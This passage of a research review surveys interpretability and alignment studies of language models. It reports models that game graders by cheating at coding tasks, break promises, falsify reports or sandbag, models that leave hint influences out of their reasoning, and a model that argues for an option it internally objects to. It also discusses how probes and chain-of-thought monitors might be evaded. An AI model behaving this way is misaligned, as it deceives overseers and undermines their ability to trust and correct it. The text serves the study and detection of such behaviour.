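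*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the J-lens to this model. The lens lists the words an internal state tends to make a model say. At the start of each reply, the researchers checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the 25 highest-ranked words. Both words appeared when someone asked for a banana bread recipe, but also when someone asked "What is 17 times 23?" or told the model to describe itself. They appeared most often on prompts that touched one of the biases. Neither word ever appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, or when the researchers used the older logit lens on the model with the aim.

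An auditor who saw these two words on an arithmetic question would have a useful lead, though the state behind them probably has no effect on that answer, because the multiplication offers no bias to exploit. The readings show that information about reward and bias can be decoded at the start of every kind of reply tested. The readings alone can't establish that this state causes the model to add chocolate to the recipe, which would take an ablation or a swap.

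Developers increasingly use language models to search other models for hidden behaviours. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, cite a benchmark on which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models hardened to resist them. To train a better auditor, they had Claude Haiku 4.5 investigate models whose instructions contained a secret behaviour. When they rewarded each investigation on its own, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established.

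Comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, provided that some of the models had no hidden behaviour. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and rarely raised false alarms. Its skill carried over to models with behaviours trained into their weights, though these may be harder to find than behaviours planted by an instruction.

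### Deception-related words before any cheating

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues made a second Anthropic model organism, which cheats at programming tasks. They trained it on synthetic documents describing specific ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning in real coding environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat on a large fraction of tasks and also became misaligned in ways that nobody had trained, much like the models fine-tuned on insecure code. Later safety training made it behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when working as a coding agent.

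Gurnee and colleagues compared four checkpoints from this process on 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. They counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud" and "secretly" appeared among the top ten words in the J-lens readout. The signal was strongest when they forced the reply to begin with "I" and read the state at that token.

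| Checkpoint | What the model had learned | Deception-related words at "I" |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Ordinary assistant behaviour | Essentially none |
| After the documents | What the cheating methods are | Many |
| After coding reinforcement learning | To cheat on a large fraction of tasks | Most |
| After safety training | To behave well in chat, but not in agentic coding | Fewer than after coding reinforcement learning |

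In one example, the user asked for a function that checks credit card numbers with a standard formula, and there was no test to cheat on. The baseline's readout contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the readouts of the other three checkpoints contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately".

The second row of the table casts doubt on Gurnee and colleagues' description of such a readout as a representation of deceptive intent. In that row, the model had read about cheating but had not yet been rewarded for it in reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that their measures of misalignment rose sharply only when the model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. If the words in the readout tracked cheating, the checkpoint trained only on documents should have looked much like the baseline, but it already had a large part of the signal.

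The documents may have created a readiness to cheat, which reinforcement learning later turned into behaviour, or the words may be left over from the subject of the documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows how easily the second can happen. It compared models' activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. Adding the difference back to the model produced text resembling the fine-tuning data. A model trained on many documents about fraud may therefore carry traces of fraud into unrelated text. This could also explain "reward" and "bias" in the other model organism, since its training also began with documents on those subjects.

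Leftover subject matter from the training documents does not fully explain the deception-related words. Such traces can show up even in random text, but these words did not appear on prompts unrelated to coding. The signal also grew during coding reinforcement learning, when the model was solving tasks and no longer training on documents about cheating. This growth is better evidence of a disposition than the presence of the words.

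Two experiments would help separate the explanations. Researchers could train a control model on documents that present the same methods as ones a well-behaved assistant refuses to use, and see whether the same words appear. They could also ablate the deception-related directions in the cheating model and count how often it still cheats. Until then, these readings are more useful for deciding where auditors should look than for estimating what a model is likely to do.

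### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model serves its grader or its user, researchers need a case in which the two disagree. Telling the model about such a disagreement works badly, because a capable model may recognise the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The model's answer looks like loyalty to users, but its reasoning suggests it was trying to please the graders.

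Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed the model's beliefs through training. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers, whether it pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. To measure it, they fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on about 9,200 synthetic documents, such as blog posts, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. No document describes how AI models respond to these preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate.

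The styles were deliberately trivial, such as single or double quotation marks. After the fine-tuning, both copies solved ordinary programming tasks that said nothing about anyone's preferences. If R is the share of solutions that use double quotes, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers double, users single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users double)

where logit R = ln(R / (1 − R)). Here "logit" means the log-odds of a rate, not the score of a token. A positive Δ means that the model's style follows the grader, and a negative Δ means that it follows users. The log-odds are useful because a style that a model already uses 95% of the time can't rise by more than five percentage points, however strongly the model responds.

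The measurement requires implanting a preference for each of the two parties. In early trials, the researchers implanted only one party's preference, and models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party held it. The models' written reasoning showed why. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Likewise, a model that cares only about users might guess that users want whatever the grader rewards. Giving the two parties directly conflicting preferences rules out this explanation.

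Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. For example, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed the share of the grader-pleasing model's solutions in a given style by 81 percentage points. The results were less clear for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on the other three sets of tasks. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and training moved it towards users but may not have fully overcome this preference.

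They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints followed the grader's style more strongly than the earlier ones did, whether it conflicted with the style preferred by users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase in following the grader was clear on short Python tasks but smaller and less certain on some others.

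The researchers also tested honesty, since a model's choice of quotation marks harms nobody. Here the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that demands honesty, and the other set swapped these two preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards completion | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
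|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, even though its documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. The other condition shows that this honesty depended on what the model believed about the grader, but an evaluator who saw only these runs would call the model trustworthy. A second task, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

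The late checkpoint also broke its promise in nearly 87% of runs before it had read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion left this rate almost unchanged, while learning that it rewards honesty changed it a great deal. By default, the model behaved as if completion was what counted. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because reading about promises makes them more salient. The gap between the two conditions is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

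If reinforcement learning produces this dependence, models trained to cheat by reward hacking should have more of it. Højmark and colleagues tested two such models, which another group had trained. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

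*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in so many ways that no single difference obviously explains the result. The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking therefore comes mainly from one o3 run, particularly from coding tasks.

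The method is purely behavioural, so it can't identify the internal state that carries the belief about the grader. However, Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish environments that were easy to cheat in from harder ones, and this distinction grew during training. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. So a state connected with the grader can influence what the model does during training without always being visible in its output.

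### Which traits reinforcement learning spreads

Reinforcement learning can only reward behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally. This makes it resemble natural selection, and several groups have used the mathematics of population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) needs two measurements from before reinforcement learning begins. One is how common a behaviour is, expressed as its log-odds L. The other is its selective advantage g, which is how far its rewards lie above those of the alternatives, in standard deviations among answers to the same prompt. In the simplest form, the log-odds then change at the rate

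dL/dt = κηg

where t counts training batches and κη is a single constant for the training recipe. A related equation for the reward itself says that average reward rises faster when the answers to a prompt differ more in reward. The developers fitted the constant on one run and used it to predict the gains in each component of the reward across 318 runs. Predicted and actual gains correlated at 0.79. The equation for behaviours also predicted whether a given misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different reward functions.

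Suppose, for illustration, that κη is 0.05 and g stays at 1, so each batch adds 0.05 to the log-odds. A behaviour that starts in 1% of answers has log-odds of about −4.6 and reaches 50% after about 92 batches. One that starts in 0.01% of answers, a hundred times rarer, has log-odds of about −9.2 and takes about 184 batches, only twice as many. A test of a few hundred answers before training would probably miss the rarer behaviour.

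The same reasoning suggests how the documents contributed to MacDiarmid's cheating model. If training on documents that described the methods made the model try them slightly more often, reinforcement learning could reward those attempts. The checkpoint trained only on documents could then rarely cheat but still have a disposition that strongly affects the results of further training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantitatively describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They checked it in experiments on several training pipelines and models. They aim to find which pressures make misaligned traits spread, so that developers can address the cause.

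Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, reward-seeking can begin as a very rare way of reasoning and still dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. This leads to the hypothesis that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

An example shows why this could happen. Suppose training lasts 100 batches and κη is 0.1. A trick that works in only one environment has an advantage of 1 there, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards has an advantage of 0.5 in every environment. With a single environment, the trick gains 100 × 0.1 × 1 = 10 in log-odds and the general strategy gains 5. With ten environments, each trick works in only ten batches, so it gains 1. The general strategy still gains 5 because it works in every batch.

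The same arithmetic applies to doing what the user intends, which also works across many environments, so varied training should favour it over narrow tricks too. A reward-seeking model scores higher than one that does what the user intends only where the grader makes mistakes. If this is right, adding more kinds of task won't remove reward-seeking unless the graders are also accurate. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a model with the intended aims, in which case training wouldn't correct it.

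Developers may not notice from their usual measurements that a model has learned a shortcut. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports experiments in four controlled environments, where models learned shortcuts such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests, or altering a score field they could reach. In some cases the normal performance score stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

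### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A disposition can also leave traces in a model's output that no reader would recognise but that affect another model trained on that output. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

In their best-known experiment, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students also picked up the trait when trained on the teacher's computer code or its written reasoning about maths problems.

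Misalignment could spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the number lists it generated. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

Several controls rule out simpler explanations:

- Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction about owls did not come to prefer owls, so number lists alone don't have this effect.
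- Students trained on numbers from a model that had learned insecure code for a security course did not become misaligned.
- Putting the number lists into a model's prompt, instead of training on them, did not pass on the trait. This suggests that the lists contain no hidden message that a model can simply read.
- The trait generally did not pass between different kinds of model. It did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which Cloud and colleagues believe started from the same initial weights.

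The last result matches a theorem that they proved. Let θ be the initial weights that teacher and student share, and let δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the original ones by about Gδ, where G is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, using squared error and a learning rate η, its weights change by

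s = ηGᵀGδ

To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, take the product of the two changes:

s·δ = η‖Gδ‖²

This product can't be negative, so whatever the prompts are about, the student's training step never moves its weights against the teacher's change. The step moves them in the direction of that change unless the teacher's outputs on those prompts haven't changed at all. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small training step of its own, the student's step also improves the student's score on the teacher's original training goal, except when the product is zero.

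A model with two weights illustrates this. Its "number" output is w₁ + w₂ and its "owl" output is w₂. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. The teacher's instruction or training raises its w₂ to 0.1, so its number output also becomes 0.1. The student trains only on that number. With a learning rate of 0.5, one gradient step on half the squared error raises both of the student's weights to 0.05. Its number output now matches the teacher's, and its owl output has risen to 0.05, although no training example involved owls.

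This argument depends on shared initialisation. Suppose another student starts with a different internal arrangement, in which the number output is w₁ − w₂ and the owl output is still w₂. Training the number output towards 0.1 raises w₁ to 0.05 and lowers w₂ to −0.05, so the owl output falls. Large networks that start from different random weights are also unlikely to connect numbers and owls in the same way.

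The theorem explains the direction of the effect but not its size. It covers one small training step towards the teacher's exact outputs, while the experiments used many steps on sampled and filtered text. How far a trait spreads in practice may therefore depend on how the student is trained.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) goes further and attributes the effect in open-weight models to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's API, and also found it in Qwen 2.5 7B. Another group later found it in Gemma 3 4B. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its API fine-tunes models, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the GPT results. LoRA can't explain every case, because Cloud and colleagues also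 found the effect in a small image classifier trained without it. The classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits by imitating a teacher model's extra outputs on random noise, but only if the two had started from the same weights.

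## What models say about their own internal states

Someone who read the teacher's number lists could not have guessed that a student trained on them would prefer owls, but they could have asked the student. Asking is the easiest way to learn about a model's states and dispositions, and it needs no access to activations. However, language models learn from text in which people describe their own minds, so a model can give a plausible account of its processing even if that account matches nothing inside it.

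### Concept injection

In 2025 Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found a way to check such accounts. He put a known concept into a model's internal state and asked the model whether it noticed anything. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* sets four conditions for calling the answer introspective:

- The report is accurate.
- It is grounded, so a different internal state would have led to a different report.
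- The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model represents the fact that it is in this state, and does more than put the state into words.

A model that calls itself a transformer meets the first condition but not the second, because it learned to say this in training.

The main experiment had four steps:

1. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 random words from the model's activations on "Tell me about" prompts.
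2. He told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. On some trials he added a concept's vector, most effectively about two thirds of the way through the network.
4. Another model judged whether the reply reported a thought before mentioning the concept, and whether it named the right one.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding on about 20% of trials. The released models gave no false positives in 100 control trials without an injection.

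Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes a model say yes by injecting the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Claiming to detect a thought might also be the easiest way for the model to bring up the injected concept, so another prompt invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of injections. Only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection when Lindsey left out the prompt's explanation and just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual.

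Even a successful report is only partly verified. When researchers injected a vector made from text in capital letters into Opus 4.1, the model connected it with shouting and also called it "overly intense". The experiment confirms the connection with loudness, but the model may have made up the description of intensity.

Injecting a concept into a model's activations can also make it report falsely. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually called it an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word had no such effect, so the answer depended partly on what the model had represented before the word appeared.

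### Detecting an injection without identifying it

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model both detected an injected concept and named it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured detection and naming separately in two large open-weight models, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of usable replies but named the right concept in at most 14%. The figures for Llama 3.1 405B were 32% and 13%. Neither model gave a false alarm in a total of 80 control trials.

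Three quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept were "apple". If the model could partly read the concept, its wrong guesses should at least be related to it. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the reply began, detection barely changed, but the model mentioned the concept much less if the injection was in the middle or later layers. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but name the concept correctly mainly because of ordinary steering, which makes a model more likely to mention the concept.

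This also helps to interpret the "lightning" experiment on Sonnet 4.5, where the J-space component of a concept supported most correct reports. The researchers had started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, so the experiment tested only whether the model could name that thought.

The open models were also more likely than Claude to say yes. At one of the best settings for detection, Qwen said it felt like it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Both rates were below its detection rate, so a tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

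*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) concludes from a similar control that Llama 3.1 8B does not have this tendency to answer "yes", but its results seem to suggest the opposite. The control question was whether 1+1=3. Across injection settings, the model's leaning towards "yes" on this question correlated almost perfectly (0.999) with its leaning on the question about injected thoughts. Its average leaning on the control was about zero, which would mean that it was as likely to agree that 1+1=3 as to deny it.

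Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, propose instead that models detect anything irregular, including odd text. They added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell altered text from altered activations.

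Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could pass Lindsey's test by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activation vector became too long. Such a rule would not represent the model's thoughts. This is a strong objection to the claim that models monitor their own states, but it matters less for whether private states have consequences, because even such a rule turns a private state into text that people can read. Readers would just learn much less from that text than its wording suggests.

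### Why models deny what they detect

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. Some features in the layers just after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions. They suppress later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer "no" when asked whether anything is there. If the disturbance is weak, the gate features stay active and the model still answers "no".

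This arrangement comes from post-training. The table shows how often three versions of Gemma claimed to detect a thought.

| Version | With an injection | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction ablated | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Before post-training, the model claims to detect a concept about as often when none is present as when one is, so its reports are uninformative. After post-training, its reports are informative but rare. The researchers suspected that post-training also teaches models to deny having thoughts, so they ablated a direction involved in refusing requests. Detection rose by 53 percentage points, with some additional false alarms. Adding a single trained vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 points without meaningfully increasing false alarms.

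Another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, could not tell injections from controls after the stage of training that used examples of good answers, but it could after the stage that used pairs of answers, one better than the other. Training on only the better answer from each pair did not have this effect.

In some cases, an outside observer can also decode a signal of an injection that the model denies. Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which their two models said "no" despite an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but the last layers suppressed this increase. On unrelated questions whose answer was no, injection lowered the ratio, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

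### Reports about learned preferences

An injected concept is a temporary state, so reports about dispositions need a different test. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to choose products for invented characters, each with five hidden weights. An option's score is

U = Σ pᵢsᵢ

where pᵢ is the character's weight for an attribute and sᵢ is the option's value on that attribute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a character weights noise at −0.8 and price at −0.2. A quiet, expensive washing machine (noise 0.1, price 0.9) scores −0.26 and a loud, cheap one (0.7, 0.2) scores −0.60, so the model learns to choose the first. The training never stated the weights or asked the model for them.

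The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to make good choices long before it could accurately describe how it made them. At an early checkpoint, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only 0.25 with the weights it reported. At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Models with 4 and 8 billion parameters also chose well, but their reports tended to be the reverse of their behaviour.

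The preferences took effect five or six layers earlier in the accurate checkpoint than in the inaccurate one. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for later layers to put it into words. In line with this, a 14-billion-parameter model gave more accurate reports when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers.

They then looked for a way to recognise trustworthy reports without knowing the truth. For each of 64 small add-on modules, they measured which parts mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two patterns were more alike in models with accurate reports (cosine similarity 0.34, against 0.08 in models with inaccurate reports). The test is promising, but all the accurate models were built on the late checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on the early checkpoint, so it may partly detect which checkpoint a model came from.

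The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports conflicting results on other kinds of self-knowledge. A model trained to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. However, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

### Changing an internal state on instruction

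Models can also change some of their internal states when told to, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it represented citrus fruits while copying a sentence. In Lindsey's version, a model was told to think, or not to think, about a word such as "aquariums" while copying a sentence. The concept was more active when the model was told to think about it, but it was still slightly above its usual level when the model was told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as the direct instruction. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the concept faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on the text.

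The same difference appears in 14 open-weight models, from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters, and it doesn't clearly grow or shrink with size. Since even the smallest models show it, the cause is probably something simple, such as attention giving more weight to a word that the prompt marks as important. The difference is therefore weak evidence that a model monitors itself.

A model that could weaken its internal representation of any concept at will might be able to evade a probe. Two Qwen3 models failed to do this while deliberately giving wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects. When they were told to suppress their internal signs of deception, they kept answering wrongly and a deception probe became no less accurate.

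*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when Sonnet 4.5 was told not to think about something, "damn" was among the top five words in its J-lens readout on 82% of trials, compared with 30% before post-training. The word never appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure to suppress the thought, but they have not shown that the failure causes the word to appear. The instruction not to think about the concept might cause it instead.

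### An objection the model does not voice

The same work provides the clearest case of a model having an internal reaction that it does not mention. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as improving animal welfare or keeping food cheap. When the model had a clear preference, they started its answer with the option it had not preferred and let it continue.

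When the researchers started the model's answer with the option it did not want, "BUT" in capitals appeared strongly in the J-lens readout immediately after that option. It was much weaker before post-training and when the researchers started the answer with the preferred option. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the unwanted option. In 11% it ended its turn, and in the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to say that it had no preferences.

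When the researchers started the model's answer with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city, or with a choice that plainly contradicted another person's stated aims, the model produced arguments for the wrong option in only 3% of cases. In nearly all the others, it corrected the error or stopped.

Reading "BUT" as an objection is an interpretation of one word in a readout, and the word might instead reflect a readiness to add a qualification. The comparison with the preferred option makes it less likely that "BUT" is just an ordinary feature of arguments. Ablating "BUT" would show whether it affects the text that follows. Either way, a reader of the finished argument would get the model's preference wrong.

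### Whether written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer

A model's written reasoning can show what influenced its answer without anyone having to ask, but it often leaves influences out. In 2025, Anthropic researchers slipped a hint suggesting an answer into questions and examined the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

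The hint can be as obvious as a tag containing the answer. All thirty models in a more recent comparison, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, still switched to wrong answers because of hints. They disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint reduced the difference to 19 points, since a model that solves the question itself has no influence to disclose.

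The original rates are uncertain because the recent comparison did not reproduce R1's results, and because a newer grading model found far more acknowledgements of the hint in the same transcripts than an older one did. The GPT-5.6 models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but outsiders can read only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit an acknowledgement.

Users often see even less when a product hides the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the output of open-weight reasoning models for words related to the hint. They appeared in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Finding such a word doesn't prove that the model acknowledged relying on the hint, but the gap is large enough to matter for these products.

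Researchers disagree about what an omitted hint means. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the test counts incomplete reasoning as false, since no short text can list everything that affected a computation. Many of the texts that failed this test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. This is a fair defence of the reasoning as an explanation, but it doesn't help a supervisor who needs to know about the influence that the reasoning omitted.

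*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) notes that a model that always mentions hints may still write other steps that play no part in reaching the answer. Researchers can delete or reword a step and see whether the answer changes, but the edited text may be something the model would never have written. Similarly, strong steering may produce internal states that the model would never reach on its own.

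### Reasoning that a model needs

Models need some of their written reasoning to reach an answer. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* compares this reasoning to a scratchpad, where a model keeps intermediate results for a task with many steps. Other reasoning accompanies an answer that the model could have given without it, and may justify that answer after the fact. Scott Emmons and colleagues proposed that models can hide an influence on their answers in the second kind of reasoning but not easily in the first, and tested this on Google's Gemini models.

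Dhoot repeated the test on 11 models in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), using questions that each model could usually answer. Simple hints stated a wrong answer, while complex hints gave a rule for finding one, such as "(X + D) mod 4", with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. If X is 23 and D is 3, the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

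Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it would have chosen the same wrong answer by chance. The excess ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was at most 5 points, and models that followed the hint wrote out the calculation. Part of this drop may have occurred because models ignored the difficult hints or couldn't decode them, not because they were more open about using them.

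Dhoot also measured how much each model needed its reasoning:

need = accuracy with written reasoning − accuracy when forced to answer at once

Most of the models needed to write out multiplications of large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Whether a written calculation is necessary can therefore depend on the model, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. Models usually wrote out the steps even when they didn't need to. For every combination of model and task, they failed to mention the hint in less than 30% of the cases where they followed it. Dhoot suspects that this habit comes from post-training and could disappear if developers trained models against a monitor.

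The distinction also helps explain the coding transcripts in which Sonnet 4.5 cheated without any sign of desperation. The model described its shortcut, which it had to work out, but it did not need to write about the internal state that made cheating more likely.

### What a report, a denial and a silence show

Lindsey's figures allow a rough estimate of how much an answer should change an observer's mind. Suppose researchers inject a concept in half of all trials, and count every unsuccessful injection trial as a denial. If the model denies detecting anything, the probability that they injected a concept is still

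(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.44

The denial lowers it only from 50% to 44%. A denial is even weaker evidence if post-training has taught the model to deny having thoughts.

A report is much stronger evidence in the same experiment. Finding no false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Even at that rate, the probability of an injection after a report is

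(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.03) ≈ 0.87

The state in question may be rare in ordinary use. If it occurs in 1% of conversations, the same calculation implies that only about 6% of reports would be correct. A lower false-alarm rate would raise that share, but 100 trials are too few to establish one. A report is also better evidence that something unusual happened than of what it was.

If a model can't decode a complex hint without writing out the steps, and the steps are missing, it probably didn't use the hint. But a model can act on a simple hint, a preference or an internal state like desperation without mentioning it, so not mentioning one of these is little evidence that it had no influence.

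## Audits and incidents involving released models

A model that acts on a hint or a preference without mentioning it can pass any test based only on its answers, so Anthropic also examines activations when it audits a model before release. It is hard to know what to look for, because a probe detects only the property its designer chose and the J-lens gives only single words.

### Turning activations into sentences

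In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives one activation vector h and writes a description z. The second sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training makes this loss as small as possible:

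loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here R(z) is the second model's reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important about h, the reconstruction gets worse, so the first model learns to include it. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − m‖²

where m is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

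This loss does not require the description to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a code that people can't read. To make this less likely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Later they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably contain little hidden code.

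The NLA's descriptions contain false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. But the researchers could check only claims about the input, which they could compare with the text. A claim that the model "suspects" something can't be checked this way, so it needs support from another method.

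Other evidence supported the NLA descriptions in several cases from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

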